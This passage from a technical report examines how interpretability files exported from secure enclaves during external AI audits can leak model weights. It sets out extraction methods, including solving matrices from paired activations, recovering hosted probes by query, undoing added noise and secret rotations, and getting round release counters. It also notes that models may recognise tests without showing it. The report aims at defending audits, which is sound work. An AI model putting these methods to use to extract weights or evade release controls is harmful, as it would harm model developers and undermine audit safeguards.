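This trial fell short of the design. Gemini's code relied on proprietary functions, so the evaluators could not check all of it, but they accepted the arrangement. Google also supplied the cloud and the service that verified the enclave. Trask and colleagues, half of whom work at Google, acknowledge both problems. They say the main bottleneck is now legal agreements and code review, not computing. *Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems with Privacy-Enhancing Technologies* (2025) reports that a 2024 rehearsal by Anthropic and the UK's AI Safety Institute, which used the public model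 GPT-2, took under two hours to run once everything was in place. A transcoder is much harder to approve than an accuracy score, so reviews of interpretability exports will probably take longer.

### The cost of running interpretability tools in an enclave

The GLM-5.1 trial did examine the model's internals, using vllm-lens, an open-source tool from the UK's AI Security Institute. McCann-Sayles and Verma report a slowdown of 33 to 38 per cent, but this range seems to combine results from two models. Their detailed figures give 33.4 per cent for GLM-5.1, and the times in the table apparently come from a model they don't name.

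| Software | Without enclave encryption | With it | Slowdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| vLLM, a standard program for running models | 0.445 s | 0.494 s | 11.1% |
| vLLM with instruction replay switched off | 1.589 s | 2.114 s | 33.1% |
| The same with vllm-lens | 1.567 s | 2.168 s | 38.3% |

vLLM normally records the instructions for producing one token and has the GPU replay them. The functions vllm-lens uses to copy activations don't run during a replay, so the researchers had to turn replay off. The CPU then sends each instruction separately over an encrypted link, which accounts for most of the extra delay.

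The percentages exclude a larger slowdown from switching off replay, which made the model about 3.5 times slower even without encryption. The complete set-up took nearly five times as long as ordinary vLLM. McCann-Sayles and Verma suggest switching replay off only for the layers under study, which should recover some of the lost speed.

Estimates for ordinary use vary too. Trask and colleagues cite an overhead below 5 per cent, while Phala measured 13 to 22 per cent for dense models on Nvidia's newer B300 processors and up to 25 per cent for mixture-of-experts models. Phala sells confidential computing, so it has a commercial reason to prefer low numbers, which makes its high ones more believable. Even a fivefold slowdown is tolerable for an audit that runs for a few days.

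The choice of tool also affects what a researcher could export. According to its announcement, *vLLM-Lens* works only with the residual stream, so it can't record the inputs and outputs of individual matrices inside a layer. This leaves a reviewer less to look for, but recordings from before the first layer can still contain rows of the embedding matrix, and final activations together with logits determine the unembedding matrix, W_U. Coding agents can also add new recording points fairly easily, according to the announcement, so the reviewer has to check which version the researcher ran.

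### Where exports fit in the proposed access levels

In January 2026, *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* proposed three levels of access for outside evaluators. The levels are meant to match the standards of "appropriate" access in the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI. The table's last column is an inference from how researchers make each artifact.

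| Level | Access to the model | Information about it | Standard in the code | Artifacts an evaluator could make |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Black-box: prompts and outputs, sometimes with written reasoning | Minimal | "Best practice" | None that require internals |
| AL2 | Grey-box: some internals, such as log-probabilities or activations | Substantial | "The state of the art" | With activations: recordings, SAEs, transcoders, probes, steering vectors and feature labels |
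| AL3 | White-box: activations, gradients and fine-tuning | Comprehensive | "More innovative" | All of these, plus artifacts that need gradients, such as attribution graphs and the J-lens |

Permission to export an artifact has to be a separate decision from permission to look at it, because an evaluator's access level is a poor guide to the risk of an export. AL2 access is enough to produce nearly every artifact, from a harmless list of labels to recordings that determine weight matrices. An evaluator with AL2 access who exports recordings from both sides of a matrix has obtained weights that the level was supposed to withhold, while a single score exported by someone with AL3 access reveals very little about the weights.

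### What to check before a file leaves

The most urgent check is for paired inputs and outputs, because these let a recipient solve for weights directly. File descriptions can be incomplete, so it's worth testing the data too. A reviewer can fit a linear map from one set of vectors in the file to another using half the tokens, then try it on the other half. If the map predicts the held-out vectors almost perfectly, the file probably determines a matrix. For recordings of the residual stream at two layers, the reviewer should first subtract the earlier vector from the later one, because layers pass most of the stream along unchanged, and this overlap would make the fit look better than it is.

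The number of tokens determines how much of a matrix W a paired recording gives away. If a file contains n linearly independent inputs of length d, with n below d, it fixes how W acts on the n-dimensional space they span. That settles this share of the matrix's numbers:

share determined = n/d

With d = 4,096, a recording of 400 tokens determines the matrix along about 10 per cent of its input directions. The practical loss could be greater, because these are the directions that similar text uses most. A few hundred tokens may be enough for a worked example in a paper but are far too few to train an SAE, which takes billions. For large recordings, it makes more sense to export activations from only one side of the matrix.

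Transcoders for every layer could help someone copy the model far more than a transcoder for one layer, and a full set also reveals the model's depth. A researcher can avoid both problems by exporting transcoders for only a few layers and giving the layers' positions as rough fractions of the total depth.

To find out whether an artifact imitates a computation, the reviewer needs to know what the artifact was trained to output and what its starting values were. An SAE trained to reproduce its own input is less worrying than a transcoder, unless its starting values were copied from the model's weights.

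The developer can also test for copied weights directly by comparing features with the model's neurons, as Shabalin and Piotrowski did. Comparing 131,072 features with every MLP row and column in one layer of Llama 3.1 8B takes about 46 trillion arithmetic operations, which a modern graphics processor can do in a few seconds. Nobody has established how many close matches are too many, but the developer could at least compare the count with the count for random vectors spread in the same way as the activations.

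Software can search the file's text for passages from users' conversations, private datasets and secret test questions, and a person should read a sample. The search should include file paths and dataset names, which can reveal things the researcher didn't mean to share. If all the texts are public, document numbers can replace the passages. Replacing private passages with numbers doesn't protect them if the file also contains their activations, because recipients may be able to recover the words from the activations.

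A file can pass all these checks and still become dangerous when combined with another. Ten recordings from both sides of the same matrix, each covering 400 different tokens, would together determine nearly all of the matrix. A decoder also reveals much more once another team publishes a table of its feature values. The company therefore needs a register that covers every team and lists the model version, layer, recording point and texts for each export.

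Das (2026), in *Beyond Attestation*, proposes enforcing cumulative limits with software that checks each release against a protected record of earlier ones, including how much each requester has already taken. Das notes that an attacker could get around a simple counter by restoring an old copy of the virtual machine, which would erase recent releases from the count, or by sending the data out through another channel, such as diagnostic logs. The proposal is one inventor's draft, not an adopted standard, and Das says the demonstration software lacks hardware protection against either attack. For a few large research files a month, a human reviewer who keeps a good register of releases may be enough.

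### Ways to make an export safer

The safest option is to export only scores and plots. Apollo Research (2026) argues that outside evaluators need white-box access, partly because models may recognise a test without any sign of this in their output. Evaluators can have that access inside the restricted environment without exporting the model's internals. But readers then can't refit a probe or look for a simpler explanation of its success.

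*Attestable Audits* (2025) offers a partial remedy, tested with a working prototype. An enclave signs the results of an agreed benchmark and publishes them to a public registry, so readers can confirm which code produced a number, but not whether the experiment was good. Plots also need care, because a scatter plot saved as vector graphics can store the exact coordinates of every point. Saving it as a raster image removes most of that precision.

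A company can also host the artifact and let outsiders query it. They can then use the whole artifact, but they depend on the company to keep it running and return honest answers. OpenAI's feature viewer and Golden Gate Claude show that hosting works as a service, but neither tested how much a determined user could extract. If users could submit their own activations to a hosted linear probe and receive exact scores, d + 1 well-chosen queries (4,097 at d = 4,096) would reveal the entire probe. Limiting users to text prevents that calculation, but hosting a probe that guards a live product would still be a mistake.

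Dropping an SAE's encoder mostly inconveniences honest users, because anyone with the decoder and some activations can search for the few directions that best rebuild each activation, or train a new encoder. A transcoder's encoder, by contrast, determines which features respond to an input, so without it the file no longer imitates the layer. Dropping the transcoder's encoder also removes any rough copies of the gate and up projections, leaving only those of the down projection, but the researcher loses the virtual weights too. There seems to be no published test of how much dropping the encoder reduces leakage.

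Rounding and added noise make activations less exact, but a recipient can undo much of the effect. Suppose a researcher adds independent noise of variance σ² to every entry of a matrix's recorded inputs. Given enough tokens, ordinary least squares then gives

Ŵ ≈ WΣ(Σ + σ²I)⁻¹

where Σ is the covariance of the original activations. In directions where the activations vary 100 times as much as the noise, the estimate is only 1 per cent too small. Where the two vary equally, it is half the true value. But a recipient who knows σ² can subtract it from the measured covariance and correct the estimate, and a careful researcher would normally publish σ². Releasing the same activations again with fresh noise also lets recipients average the two copies, so the researcher should keep one noisy copy and reuse it.

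Adding noise can harm honest research more than it hinders theft. It changes the within-class covariance from Σ to Σ + σ²I, which has the same effect on a probe as increasing λ by σ² in Sadeghi and Becker's formula. Heavy noise therefore pushes the probe towards the simple difference of means, which was much worse at detecting truthfulness and sentiment in their tests.

Noise didn't stop the text-recovery attacks in *Depth Gives a False Sense of Privacy*, and compressing the weights barely hindered the attack by Carlini and colleagues. But both attacks differ from solving for weights using exported activations, and tests of noise or rounding against that are hard to find.

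### Applying a secret rotation

A less obvious option is to rotate every vector before export and keep the rotation secret. A rotation R is a d × d matrix with RᵀR = I. The researcher replaces each vector u with Ru, so the numbers in the file no longer match the model's own coordinates. For any two vectors u and v,

(Ru)·(Rv) = uᵀRᵀRv = u·v

Every inner product between features stays the same, and so do their lengths and the angles between them. For a whole dictionary D, the table of inner products is

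(RD)ᵀ(RD) = DᵀRᵀRD = DᵀD

The rotation therefore hides the basis, meaning the coordinate system the model uses, but leaves the geometry intact.

| What the recipient might want | Effect of rotating every vector with the same R |
|---|---|
| Similarities and clusters among features | None |
| The hidden dimension | None |
| A working SAE for the activations in the same file | None, provided R is also applied to its encoder, decoder and decoder bias |
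| Virtual weights in a cross-layer transcoder | None |
| A probe or steering vector for the real model | Unusable without R |
| A weight matrix W, solved from inputs and outputs | Becomes WRᵀ if only the inputs are rotated |

This is close to ideal for studying how a model arranges its concepts, but it loses information about which individual entries of the residual stream are unusually large.

The last row shows why rotation does not protect against copying. The recipient has both the rotated inputs and a matrix that works with them. In most current models, someone who has recovered every matrix in rotated form can build a model with the same outputs as the original, after absorbing some scaling factors from the normalisation steps into the neighbouring matrices.

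A recipient can also discover R from vectors whose original values are known. If the columns of A are d independent original vectors and the columns of B are their rotated versions, then B = RA and

R = BA⁺

A recipient of a rotated export B = RA can estimate the rotation R if they have the original activations A. An earlier unrotated export on the same texts would supply A. If the closed model was trained further from an open-weight one, the open model's activations might supply a rough version of A. The recipient could then calculate BAᵀ, factor it by singular value decomposition into USVᵀ, and take UVᵀ as the best estimate of R. Using a new rotation for each export limits the damage if one rotation becomes known, but a recipient can still align two exports that contain the same vectors.

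Nobody seems to have tested secret rotations on exported interpretability files. The nearest experiment is Li and colleagues' successful attack on shuffling, which is a special case of rotation or reflection. A fixed rotation would be easier to undo than a shuffle that changed every time, because every vector in the file is rotated the same way and the recipient can solve the equations without lining anything up first.

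Rotation is therefore best suited to files that pose little risk of revealing weights but contain directions the developer would rather others not use, such as a labelled SAE with refusal features. It is very easy to apply, but the developer has to store R, or the random seed that generated it, as carefully as the original directions. An assessor working inside the company could use R to restore the published file to the model's coordinates and check that the features behave as the paper claims.
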